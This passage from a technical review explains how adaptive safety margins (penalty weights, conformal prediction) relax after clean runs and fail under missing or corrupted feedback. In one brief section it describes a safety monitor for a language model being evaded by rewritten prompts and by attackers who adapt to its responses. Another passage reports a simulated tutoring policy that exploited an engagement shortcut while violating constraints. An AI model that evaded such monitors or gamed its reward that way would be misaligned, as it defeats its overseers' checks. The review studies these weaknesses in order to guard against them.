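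In a simple model, the cost J falls at a rate of k(λ − λ*), where λ is the weight and λ* is the weight that would hold the cost steady. The weight rises at a rate of η(J − d), where η is the step size and d is the limit on the cost. The cost then swings around the limit forever, with a period of 2π/√(kη). A larger step size speeds up the swings but doesn't make them die out.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) responded with the PID Lagrangian method, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They recognized the usual update as integral control and added proportional and derivative terms. With g for the excess cost J − d, the weight becomes

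λ = max{0, K_P × g + K_I × (sum of past g) + K_D × (rate of change of g)}

The proportional term raises the weight as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the excess shrinks, even if the total has not yet changed. In the simple model, this alone makes the swings die out. The derivative term raises the weight while the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. Conformal PID control later used a similar approach for prediction sets.

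With PID control, the designer has to choose three gains instead of one step size. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID control is very sensitive to these gains, and that gains that work for one task often fail on another. They propose active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which continually estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything except the penalty weight, including noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the weight to cancel that effect. Both the usual update and the PID version are special cases of their rule.

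The method also replaces the fixed limit with one that starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly to d. Requiring the policy to remove a large excess all at once makes the weight jump and the cost overshoot. The gradual limit avoids this by allowing violations early in training, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real machine. On standard simulated tasks, the method reduced the violation rate by up to 74% and the average cost by up to 67%. These are the largest improvements, so they don't indicate what to expect on a new task.

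Some newer methods replace the single weight with a neural network that gives each state its own weight, so the penalty can be high beside a cliff and low in an open field. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network also raises the penalty in safe places near a hazard. The paper's method adds a second penalty that responds immediately to the current violation, which makes up for the delay in the learned weights.

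### Pessimistic estimates of danger

The penalty weight changes what a policy learns, but the policy can still take dangerous actions while it learns. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that checks each action before taking it. The check uses a safety critic, a neural network trained to estimate how likely an action is to lead to failure. Training pushes these estimates up for actions that the policy tends to choose but that are rare in the recorded data, so the critic tends to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions.

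The policy proposes an action, and the system carries it out only if the estimated danger is below a threshold. Otherwise, the policy proposes another, up to 100 times, and if none passes, the system takes the one that seems least dangerous. The threshold depends on recent failures:

threshold = (1 − discount factor) × (accepted failure rate − failure rate in the last round)

The discount factor, a number slightly below 1, sets how much later events count compared with earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accepted failure rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.001 after a round without failures and 0.0004 after a round with 6% failures. At 10% failures, it reaches zero, and practically every action fails the check. The critic's degree of pessimism is fixed, but the check becomes stricter after failures. The threshold depends only on the last round's failures, so one lucky round can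 loosen it fully.

In five sets of simulated robot tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods. It can't avoid failures altogether, because the critic learns only from examples what counts as a failure.

A system could instead tune its pessimism from returns, the total reward per episode, by becoming less cautious whenever that raised the return. This would be a poor guide to safety unless the reward already penalised violations. In *MC-CPO* (2026), a simulated tutoring system trained without constraints learned to rely almost entirely on a shortcut that raised student engagement. Its return was 0.999, close to the maximum, but it violated the safety constraints in nearly every episode. With a penalty weight and other restrictions on its actions, violations were close to zero after the initial phase, but the return was only 0.600, about what theory predicts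 for a safe policy, so tuning from returns would have favoured the unsafe version.

### Violations during training

That initial phase matters if the system learns on real equipment or with real people. The standard theory for penalty weights covers the policy at the end of training and doesn't guarantee that earlier policies are safe. Several recent methods therefore restrict the actions themselves.

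*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns which actions are permissible in each state and blocks the others. The method's violation rate was highest at the start, before it had learned the rules, and then fell quickly to almost zero. Throughout training, the rate stayed below those of PPO (a standard learning algorithm) and PPO with a penalty weight.

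*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a predictive controller as a shield that steps in before an unsafe action. Over ten training runs, plain PPO violated its constraints in 4.6% of episodes, while PPO with the shield had no violations. The shield reduced the final reward from 959 to 843. It stepped in most often early in training, when its estimate of the constraints was still rough. Unlike a penalty weight, the shield didn't need a violation to make the system more cautious.

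*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) gives a theoretical limit on the total number of violations. Its algorithm begins with an estimation phase of fixed length, in which its policies may be unsafe, and then uses only policies that its estimates show to be safe. With high probability, all the violations occur in the first phase, so the total stays the same however long the system runs afterwards. A guarantee on the average rate of violations, with a positive target, lets the total grow with the length of the run.

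Such a guarantee relies on the early estimates staying valid. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) covers environments that change. A policy that was safe in light traffic may cause a burst of violations while it adapts to dense traffic. The paper's system forecasts how much conditions are about to change. If the forecast change is larger than the largest changes from which the system recovered quickly in training, it tightens its limit on risky actions before any violation occurs.

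In a simulated motorway merge with frequent changes in traffic, the method reduced violations mainly in the short periods after each change. It depends on accurate forecasts of these changes and on an estimate, learned in training, of how fast the system can recover. A new kind of change could make both the forecast and the estimate wrong at once.

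## Why can a quiet record relax caution too early?

A feedback rule with a positive target for violations settles only when they occur at the target rate. When they occur less often, it loosens caution, and if none occur, it keeps loosening until some do, so it finds the limit by crossing it. This does little harm when each violation is minor and the next one comes soon, as with a room that is slightly too cold for an hour. But if nothing goes wrong for a long time, the rule can remove most of the safety margin before a violation stops it.

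### A long run without a miss

With a target miss rate of 1% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, adaptive conformal inference lowers its working level by 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495 after a miss and raises it by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 after a success. Each miss therefore tightens the rule 99 times as much as a success loosens it, but 9,800 successes in a row still add 0.49 and take the level from 0.01 to 0.50. The forecaster's cut-off, which at first covered 99% of the errors on file, is now the median error and covers half of them. Bringing the level back to 0.01 takes 99 misses in a row.

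In practice, some successes would come between the misses, because the sets widen as the level falls. Suppose that errors after the quiet period again resemble those on file, so that a level of 0.5 produces a miss half the time. The simplified calculation without randomness that Gibbs and Candès use then gives about 64 misses in the first 200 steps, where the target allows 2, and about 107 in the first 1,000, where the target allows 10. Yet the miss rate over the whole run of 10,800 steps would be 0.99%, very close to the 1% target.

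A daily stock forecast takes about 39 years to go through 9,800 steps, while a robot that measures its distance from people five times a second takes about 33 minutes. Changing the step size doesn't remove the problem. If the step size is ten times as large, the level reaches 0.50 after 980 successes and returns after 10 misses. If it is a tenth as large, the same changes take 98,000 successes and 990 misses.

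### When the level drifts

If the data are stable and the forecaster sees every outcome, such a long run without a miss is practically impossible. At a level of 0.01, the forecaster misses about once in 100 steps, and it misses more often as the level rises. The chance of going even 360 steps without a miss is about 1 in 1,000, and by then the level would have risen only to 0.028.

A much longer run with no recorded misses must have some cause. Conditions may have become unusually easy, as when a robot set up for a busy hall spends a holiday among a few slow walkers. Or the misses may be continuing unrecorded because a sensor has failed or nobody files a report.

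Replacing old errors with new ones gives some protection. In the stock experiment, the forecaster kept only the last 1,250 errors. With a 1% target, 1,250 consecutive easy days would raise the level to about 0.07. By then every stored error would come from the easy period, so the forecaster would start to miss about 7% of the time, and the misses would bring the level back down. But the cut-off would now be a quantile of small errors, so the forecaster would still be badly prepared if difficult conditions returned.

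Relaxing caution during an easy period is correct by the rule's own standard, because the ideal level is higher when errors are small. It becomes a problem when conditions worsen faster than the rule can tighten.

### A margin that shrinks during a run of violations

The heating controller of Oldewurtel and colleagues compares its 10% target with the share of violations since the start. Suppose it has run for 900 hours without a violation, and then every hour brings one. With their setting of γ = 0.7, the margin changes as follows:

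| Violations in a row | Share of violations since the start | Change in the margin at that hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −14.1% |
| 50 | 5.3% | −6.8% |
| 99 | 9.9% | −0.1% |
| 100 | 10.0% | none |
| 150 | 14.3% | +6.1% |

The controller relaxes the margin after each of the first 99 violations. It starts to tighten only at the 101st.

In general, after n clean steps the running average needs nα/(1 − α) violations in a row to rise back to the target α. Adaptive conformal inference needs the same number of misses to return its level to where it started, which is where the 99 in the earlier example comes from. But adaptive conformal inference tightens a little after every miss, while the running-average rule keeps loosening until the average is back at α.

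A heating controller could plausibly go 900 hours without a violation in a warm summer, when the room stays above 21°C without any heating. By autumn the margin would be almost zero, and the room would fall below the limit in about half the hours. The average violation rate would then take 225 hours, more than nine days, to reach 10%. Recovery after that would also be slow, because the rule rescales a margin that is already close to zero. Even if every hour were a violation, restoring the original margin would take about 700 hours.

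### Integrator windup

Control engineers call a closely related problem integrator windup. An integral controller adds up past errors and acts on the total. Suppose such a controller runs a heater on a freezing morning. The heater is already at full power, so a larger total can't make it heat any faster, but the total keeps growing while the room is cold. When the room reaches the right temperature, the total is so large that the heater stays at full power. The room then overheats until enough errors in the opposite direction have brought the total down.

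The working level of adaptive conformal inference is also a running total. In an empty hall, a robot won't come too close to anyone, whatever its margin. The rule still adds each outcome without a violation to the total, and when people return, it takes a run of violations to bring the total down.

The usual fix is to stop adding to the running total while the controller's output makes no difference. Similarly, Oldewurtel and colleagues stopped updating the margin during hours when the room was far from its limit.

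A cap on the total relaxation also helps, but only if it takes effect early enough. Oldewurtel and colleagues suggest never making the margin larger than its cautious starting value, but their rule lets it shrink all the way to zero. The working level has a natural cap slightly above 1, but by the time the level reaches it, the forecaster outputs the empty set. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, this takes 19,800 clean steps.

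### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could reasonably be, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. If p were larger than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The table applies this to the run of 9,800 clean steps:

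| True chance of harm per step | Chance of no harm in 9,800 steps | Clean steps needed for a 95% bound this low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3 million |

The quiet record is strong evidence against a harm that occurs once in 1,000 steps. But a machine that does serious harm once in 10,000 steps would have a 38% chance of producing the same record. Over those steps, adaptive conformal inference would have cut its coverage of past errors from 99% to 50%.

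Even this overstates the case for the rule, because the bound assumes that the chance of harm stays the same. Here the margin kept shrinking, so nearly all of the clean steps were taken at wider margins than the current one and provide little evidence about how safe the current margin is.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the same difficulty on the road. In its example, a developer records 100 million miles of driving, uses the recordings to build simulations and then completes 10 million test miles without an incident. A kind of event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of never occurring in the test drives. If there are ten such kinds of event, three or four will probably be missing from the recordings. Together, the missing ones would occur about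 once every 27 million miles after the cars go on sale. If they were fatal, the cars would have far more fatal crashes than a target of one per 100 million miles allows.

The developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the cars meet that target. Koopman and Wagner add that changing the software during testing or favoring easy miles can undermine the evidence. A feedback rule has similar problems, since it keeps changing the system it is testing and often gets its longest clean runs when conditions are easy.

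### Frequent small errors and rare severe ones

Counting minor errors as well as serious ones keeps the level of caution from drifting, because the rule then records a miss every hundred steps or so instead of going long stretches without one. But minor errors make up nearly all of the count, so they set the margin.

Suppose that 1 miss in 1,000 is severe. With a target miss rate of 1%, one step in 100,000 produces a severe miss. If severe misses become ten times as common while minor ones become slightly rarer, the total stays at 1% and the level doesn't change. When a severe miss occurs, the standard rule adjusts the level by the same amount as for any other miss, and 99 successes cancel that adjustment.

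Counting only severe misses, with a target of 1 in 100,000, creates a different problem. If the step size is still 0.005, one miss lowers the level from near zero to about −0.005, and each success raises it by only 0.00000005, so the forecaster would output the full set for the next 100,000 steps. A much smaller step size would avoid this, but the margin would hardly respond until many severe misses had occurred.

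Oldewurtel and colleagues suggest that, in some applications, the controller should count violations separately for each constraint. That would at least stop frequent breaches of a minor limit from determining the margin for a serious one. But the serious limit would then have its own short and mostly clean record, and a short record makes the 3/n bound large.

### Near misses and people

A quiet record can similarly mislead people who are deciding when to relax a safety margin. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance played a role in averting failure. In its first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure.

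Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated vehicle and had estimates of wheel damage. All of them saw data on failures, but only one group also got a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which makes their choice harder to defend as a sensible response to new evidence.

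A rule that records violations as 1 or 0 treats near misses as successes. If a robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from people and passes someone at 51, the software records no violation and narrows the margin, just as it would in an empty hall. The log also gives a supervisor no sign of the near miss.

Later work found a similar effect with natural hazards. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies of flood insurance and hurricane evacuation in which people who had experienced near misses took fewer precautions. Both professional risk experts and the general public showed the effect. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a further paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which reports that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

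The same event can also look like a disaster that almost happened. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these two readings "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city can suggest that the city is safe or that it was lucky. In Dillon's research, people given information that stressed how close the harm had been were more likely to take precautions than people given the resilient version.

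A study with a different design found that near misses made people slightly more careful. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates played a computer game for 400 rounds. In each round they chose a house in one of three villages. One village was safe. In another, disasters struck in 1% of rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, disasters struck in 10% of rounds and hit 9% of the houses. The risk to any one house was therefore 0.9% per round in both dangerous villages. A near miss was a disaster that damaged other houses in the player's village but not the player's own.

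| What the disaster hit | Rise in share who moved: rare, large disasters | Rise in share who moved: frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own house | 53 points | 45 points |
| Only other houses in the village | 14 points | 8 points |

Disasters in other villages had no detectable effect. The 14-point estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3 to 26) because about nine in ten near misses happened in the village with frequent, small disasters.

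These results may be consistent with the earlier ones. The screen marked the damaged houses in black next to the player's own, which probably made the near miss look like a narrow escape. It also displayed the exact risks throughout, so players had less need to judge the danger from experience. The main measure was whether players moved in the next round, which may reflect brief alarm rather than a lasting change in caution.

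Caution faded quickly even among players whose own houses had been hit. After their first disaster, 70% moved house, but the share who moved fell to 25% in the next round and 20% in the one after that. Many of the moves were to another house in the same village. Of the 841 players, 261 suffered at least three disasters, so any of them who had fled to the safe village must have gone back. Although the risk to each house was the same, only 28% of players left the village after frequent, small disasters, compared with 52% after rare, large ones.

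Caution can also fade without any near miss. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked 160 people to step onto a virtual-reality plank that appeared to hang hundreds of feet above the ground. Each person had 15 turns of 20 seconds and could walk as far as they liked. On average, people walked further over the turns, while their anxiety and excitement declined. Those whose anxiety or excitement fell faster tended to increase their risk-taking more.

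However, the real plank was one centimetre high, and all the participants knew that the drop was virtual. They may have grown bolder partly because they correctly inferred that nothing bad could happen. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis. The study is good evidence that repetition without harm makes people bolder, but it can't separate misplaced confidence from accurate learning.

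Organisations don't have to relax after near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that the American airlines studied by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley learned from close calls, though not as much as they could have. Aviation has a formal category for such events, which covers any occurrence that "could have affected the safety of operation", so an airline can record a close call as a warning even when the flight lands safely.

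### The case for relaxing

A rule that never relaxed would keep every unnecessary margin it acquired. Such margins waste heating energy, slow factories down and can leave a robot stuck in a crowd. Koopman and Wagner point out that delaying self-driving cars would lead to avoidable deaths if the cars would be safer than human drivers. They also see a circular problem. Only large-scale use can show how safe the cars are, but a developer has to justify that use before the evidence exists.

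They therefore accept deploying the cars under uncertainty, provided that testing and sound engineering already give good reason to expect them to be safe. The developer must then monitor the cars closely and respond to every incident, including near misses, rather than wait for several fatal crashes. If near misses are much more common than crashes, they can reveal problems sooner. But the purpose of this feedback is to find and fix faults, whereas a margin rule reduces caution after each step without a violation.

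A clean record is also evidence of safety, and sometimes strong evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a machine violates its limit once in 100 steps or once in 1,000. After 300 clean steps, the lower rate is about 15 times as likely as the higher one, and relaxing is reasonable. If the candidates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the same 300 steps make the lower rate only about 1.03 times as likely, so a decision to relax would rest on the engineer's original guess.

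People can also worry too much about the opposite danger, that unnecessary caution will make the public ignore later warnings. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions.

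How much a system loses by keeping a margin also depends on whether the margin restricts what it does. In an empty hall, a robot can take the shortest route even with a wide margin, so it gains nothing from narrowing it. In a busy hall, a wide margin forces detours, and a narrower one would save time. Each clean pass through the busy hall also gives some information about whether the margin is large enough.

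## What happens when some violations are never seen?

A feedback rule controls only the violations that reach its log. Suppose that a robot's sensors detect each violation with probability p, and that the software counts every undetected one as a clean outcome. The rule then holds the rate of detected violations at the target α. Detected violations are a share p of all violations, so

p × true rate = α, which gives true rate = α/p

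With a target of 1% and only a fraction p = 0.2 of violations detected, the true rate is 5%. The log shows 1%, so nobody reading it can tell that anything is wrong. If a sensor ages and p falls from 1 to 0.2, the detected rate first drops to 0.2%. The rule then narrows the margin until the detected rate is back at 1%, which raises the true rate to 5%. If p is below the target rate α, the detected rate can't reach the target even when every step is a violation, so the margin keeps shrinking.

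A designer who knew p could correct for this by lowering the target for detected violations to αp, here 0.2%. But the log contains no information about p, so someone has to measure it separately.

Feedback can go missing in several ways, and not all of them do this much harm:

| What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Some reports are false | A faulty sensor reports a clear path when someone is too close |
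| Outcomes go missing at random | A factory inspects one item in ten, chosen by lot |
| The answer appears only if the prediction set contains it | A user can pick out the right document only if the search engine returned it |
| Only the chosen action has an outcome | A shop sees its sales at the price it charged, but not at other prices |

If the system can detect that an outcome is missing, it can leave the margin unchanged at that step instead of narrowing it.

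### False reports

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when noise, communication failures or manipulation cause some misses to be reported as successes (hidden misses) or some successes as misses (false alarms). Its bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target adds two terms to the usual bound. The larger is the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of hidden misses, divided by the number of steps. In the sensor example, hidden misses make up 4% of steps and there are no false alarms, so this term is 4 percentage points, equal to the gap between 5% and 1%.

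Random errors that are equally likely in both directions make the rule too cautious instead. Most outcomes are successes, so more successes turn into false alarms than misses turn into false successes. If a share f of reports is wrong, the rule settles at a true miss rate of

(α − f)/(1 − 2f)

With α = 10%, the true miss rate is 5.6% when f = 5% and zero when f = 10%. If f is above 10%, even the full prediction set produces too many reported misses, and the cut-off rises without limit. In a test on 10,000 images, the prediction sets grew larger as the share of false reports increased.

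One of the paper's two proposed repairs is to ignore impossible reports. If the set contains every possible label, a reported miss must be false, and if the set is empty, a reported success must be false. Ignoring these reports stops the cut-off from drifting without limit, but the rule still adjusts to false reports at ordinary cut-offs.

The other repair adds tests in which the forecaster deliberately outputs either the full set, which never misses, or the empty set, which always does. It estimates f from how often the reports on these tests are wrong. If f is 10%, it then counts each reported miss as 1.125 misses and each reported success as −0.125 misses, which gives the right total on average.

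This correction assumes that both kinds of error are equally likely. The assumption fails for a sensor that overlooks people but never raises a false alarm, and tests with the full set would not reveal this. Only a known miss can show whether the log records misses. Deliberately causing a miss is harmless when labelling images, but it could injure someone in a factory. The factory could instead move a dummy too close to the robot and check whether the software records a violation.

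### Outcomes that go missing at random

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, introduce intermittent quantile tracking for outcomes that the system observes only some of the time. If pₜ is the probability of observing the outcome at step t, the cut-off q changes only after an observed outcome:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α)

Dividing by pₜ gives more weight to outcomes from situations that the system rarely observes. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of items by day and by night, and inspects half of the day's items but a tenth of the night's. If forecasts miss for 5% of items by day and 35% by night, the miss rate is 10% among inspected items but 20% among all items. An unweighted rule with a 10% target would leave the cut-off roughly unchanged. The weighted rule counts each day inspection twice and each night inspection ten times, so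 it responds to the true rate and raises the cut-off.

With a constant γ and scores between 0 and B, the bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target is (B + γ/p)/(γT), where p is the lowest observation probability. For B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, this is 30/T, compared with 21/T when the system observes everything. The bound therefore grows by less than half, even though the system may observe as few as one outcome in ten on average. But the proof averages over which outcomes the system happens to observe, so a single run can do worse. If the system observes 100 outcomes out of 1,000 and the miss rate is 10%, chance alone typically puts the miss rates of the observed and unobserved outcomes about 3 percentage points apart.

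Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon's share price, revealing only 10% of the prices. With a large step size, the weighting produced much wider intervals than the unweighted rule. With smaller steps, the intervals were narrow and coverage stayed near its target.

They then used the method to train robots to imitate an expert. The expert can take over while the robot works, and the robot observes what the expert would do only when that happens. A miss occurs when the expert's action falls outside an interval around the robot's own choice. When the intervals become wide, the robot asks for help, which also gives it more outcomes to learn from.

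In simulation, a robot moved a cup to a goal while the expert stepped in at random 20% of the time. When the expert switched to a new goal, the expert's share of the work immediately rose to about 60% with the new method. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an older method that mainly asks for help when several copies of the robot's policy disagree. The miss rate peaked at 40% with the new method and later settled at about 20%, while with EnsembleDAgger it peaked at 100% and settled at about 40%. The two methods performed similarly when the expert's goal stayed the same. In a test with a real robot arm, the expert switched from wiping a whiteboard in a straight line to wiping it in a zigzag. The robot asked for help more often with the new method and learned a clearer zigzag.

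The long-run guarantee can't explain much of this, because the cut-offs restarted in every episode and each attempt at the simulated task lasted at most 100 steps. The researchers also knew the 20% probability exactly because they set it themselves. A real supervisor probably steps in more often when the robot is about to make a mistake. The observed outcomes would then include too many misses, making the robot more cautious than it needs to be. If the supervisor mostly checked easy cases, the robot would not be cautious enough.

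With so few outcomes, it helps to use what the designer already knows about the errors. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, keep the weighting but use mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that can change the scale on which steps are measured. The designer supplies a rough guess at the distribution of scores, and the cut-off then moves in smaller steps where more scores are expected. Their guarantee holds on average over which feedback arrives, and the bound grows as the lowest observation probability falls.

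The researchers tested the method on locating devices in three buildings from radio signals, with a 50%, 30% or 10% chance of receiving feedback. The miss rate approached its 10% target, and the quantile loss was lower than with the weighted rule that used no prior knowledge. Another method that used the same prior knowledge but had no coverage guarantee ended with a miss rate above the target.

### Labels seen only inside the prediction set

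In document search, the system's caution determines which errors it records. Suppose a search engine sets its cut-off to cover 90% of recorded errors, but records an error only when the right document was among the results. The largest 10% of errors are never recorded, so a new cut-off that covers 90% of the recorded errors covers only 81% of all errors. If the engine starts a new record each time, coverage drops to 73% in the next round and is below 50% by the seventh.

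*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) describes this loop and a method that avoids it. "Semi-bandit" here means that the user identifies the right document if it is in the results and otherwise reports only that it is missing. The method records each miss as an error exactly at the current cut-off. The real error is larger, but the method needs only the number of errors beyond the cut-off, not their sizes.

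The method starts by returning every document and only tightens the cut-off from there. To avoid tightening it because of a lucky sample, the method adds an allowance of √(ln T/t) to the estimated miss rate after t of T searches. With 10,000 searches and a target miss rate of 10%, the allowance alone exceeds 10% for the first 921 searches, so each of those searches returns every document. The allowance is still 3 percentage points at the end.

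In return, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, no set in the run is smaller than the ideal one. This guarantee is much stronger than one on the long-run average, but it requires independent data from a source that never changes. If errors later grow, the method can't loosen the cut-off again.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of stable data and allows an opponent who reacts to earlier sets. Its algorithm chooses at random among K cut-offs, favouring those that have done well. If the set contains the answer, the algorithm can calculate how every other cut-off would have done, but if the set misses, it can infer only that all tighter cut-offs would have missed too.

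For targets below 50%, the limit on excess misses holds with high probability and shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K ln K/T), where K is the number of cut-offs and T is the number of steps. The limit is very loose. With 200 cut-offs and 50,000 steps, as in the paper's image test, its main term is more than 30 percentage points. The method did better than that in the test, where the miss rate came close to its 15% target even when the scoring changed during the run. In a second test, on predicting noise from aircraft wings, the method of Ge and colleagues became less reliable after the inputs changed. The new method stayed cautious, but its prediction sets were larger.

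Both methods need to know whether each set missed. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, show that the basic update works with that information alone. For example, a ride-hailing app deciding how many drivers to contact for each request needs to learn only whether the request found a driver, not which one. The long-run success rate then reaches its target on any sequence of requests. If the requests are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average cost also approaches that of a benchmark policy that knows the distribution.

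A missing label is therefore a much smaller problem than a missing violation. Without the label, the rule can still meet its target, though it may need larger sets. But if a user who can't find a document closes the page, and the software counts the search as a success, the α/p calculation applies again.

### Paying for labels

Some systems get no feedback on the predictions they use. For example, a safety monitor for a language model might send a few prompts to a person to label and classify the rest itself, with nobody checking those classifications.

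*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case called OCPQ. In each round, OCPQ either outputs a prediction set or obtains the correct label, but never both. It obtains the label with probability T^(−1/3), where T is the planned number of rounds. The algorithm sets this probability itself, so nobody has to estimate it. From each label, the algorithm can work out how every possible threshold would have done in that round, and it gives these results extra weight to make up for the rounds without labels.

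The designer chooses a coverage level β, and expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3)

where K is the number of thresholds. Buying a label counts as a miss, since the system makes no prediction in that round. With 32 thresholds, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Labels bought | Share of rounds | Largest shortfall in expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 23.6 points |
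| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 4.7 points |
| 125 million | 250,000 | 0.2% | 0.9 points |

The share of labelled rounds falls as the run gets longer, but the number of labels still grows. The guarantee falls short of β, and halving that shortfall takes eight times as many rounds. At 8,000 rounds, a designer who sets β to 90% gets a guarantee of only about 66%.

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on prompts from 14 categories, one safe and 13 risky. The underlying classifier was right 79% of the time on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. OCPQ requested labels for about 5% of the prompts, and its coverage stayed above the guaranteed level. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced only modestly smaller prediction sets at similar coverage.

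On the rewritten prompts, with β at 75% and 64 thresholds, OCPQ's sets contained three categories on average and coverage was 72%. Counting only the rounds with a prediction, coverage was about 76%, so the monitor still left out the right category in roughly one in four of those rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the whole sequence of prompts is fixed in advance, which would not hold if attackers changed their prompts after seeing how the monitor responds.

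### Actions not taken

A shop choosing between two prices needs reliable sales forecasts for both, but each day it learns its sales at only one. Suppose quiet and busy days are equally common, but 90% of the days with a discount are quiet. If the forecast of discounted sales misses on 5% of quiet days and 55% of busy ones, it misses on 10% of discount days, which is exactly the target rate. If the shop offered the discount every day, the forecast would miss 30% of the time.

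*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that more data does not solve this problem. Adaptive conformal inference still meets its long-run target for the actions taken, however the system chooses them. But in some constructed cases, a separate cut-off for each action, calibrated on the days when the system took that action, leaves a coverage gap that never disappears. In one simulation, the system sometimes chose an action with a probability of only 1 in 1,000, and a nominal 90% prediction set covered only about 42% of the outcomes that this action would have had.

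Their remedy is to keep a separate working level for each action and multiply each observed miss by 1/π, where π is the probability of choosing that action at that step. Steps where the action isn't chosen count as having no miss. The α/p calculation makes the same mistake, but here the larger weight on each observed miss cancels it out on average.

The weights make rare actions hard to calibrate. Suppose π = 0.001, the run lasts T = 20,000 steps, and the step size is √(π/T), about the size Qiao and colleagues use. One observed miss then counts as 1,000 misses and lowers the working level from 0.1 to about −0.12. The set for that action stays infinite for about the next 5,500 steps, unless another miss lowers the level further.

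The results of a simulation with five actions show how misleading the log can be:

| Method | Coverage for actions taken | Coverage gap for the worst action |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 90.0% | 23.3 points |
| Weighted version | 96.9% | 2.5 points |

Someone who looked only at the log would prefer the first method, because its coverage was exactly on target. Its sets were also about 28% narrower than ideal, which would look like an advantage.

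The weighted method requires a known probability for each action, and every action must have some minimum chance of being chosen. The shop would therefore have to offer the discount on some busy days, even if it expected to lose money. The choice also can't depend on anything missing from the records, such as a manager's hunch about demand.

When the researchers gave the method wrong probabilities, its gap rose to 25 points, the same as without weighting. A second version also uses a model that predicts misses, so that errors in the probabilities matter less if the model is accurate. This version's gap was 3 points in the same test.

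The benefit was much smaller in tests built on real data. For recommendations at an online clothing shop, the gap was between 2 and 3 points with or without weighting, and for a portfolio of American shares it fell only from 2.4 to 1.9. In these tests, the choice of action apparently had little to do with the size of the forecast errors.

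## What evidence should be required before caution is relaxed?

A system can keep its margin until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the violation rate is too high, instead of loosening after every clean step. Suppose a robot may narrow its margin only if violations occur on fewer than 1% of steps. If the steps are independent, the calculation behind the 3/n bound shows that the robot needs at least 299 steps without a violation to reject a rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. Rejecting a rate of 0.01% or more would take at least 29,956.

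A robot that measures its distance from people five times a second can collect about 300 observations in one minute and about 30,000 in 100 minutes. A daily stock forecast would need more than a year to collect the smaller record and about 119 years to collect the larger one.

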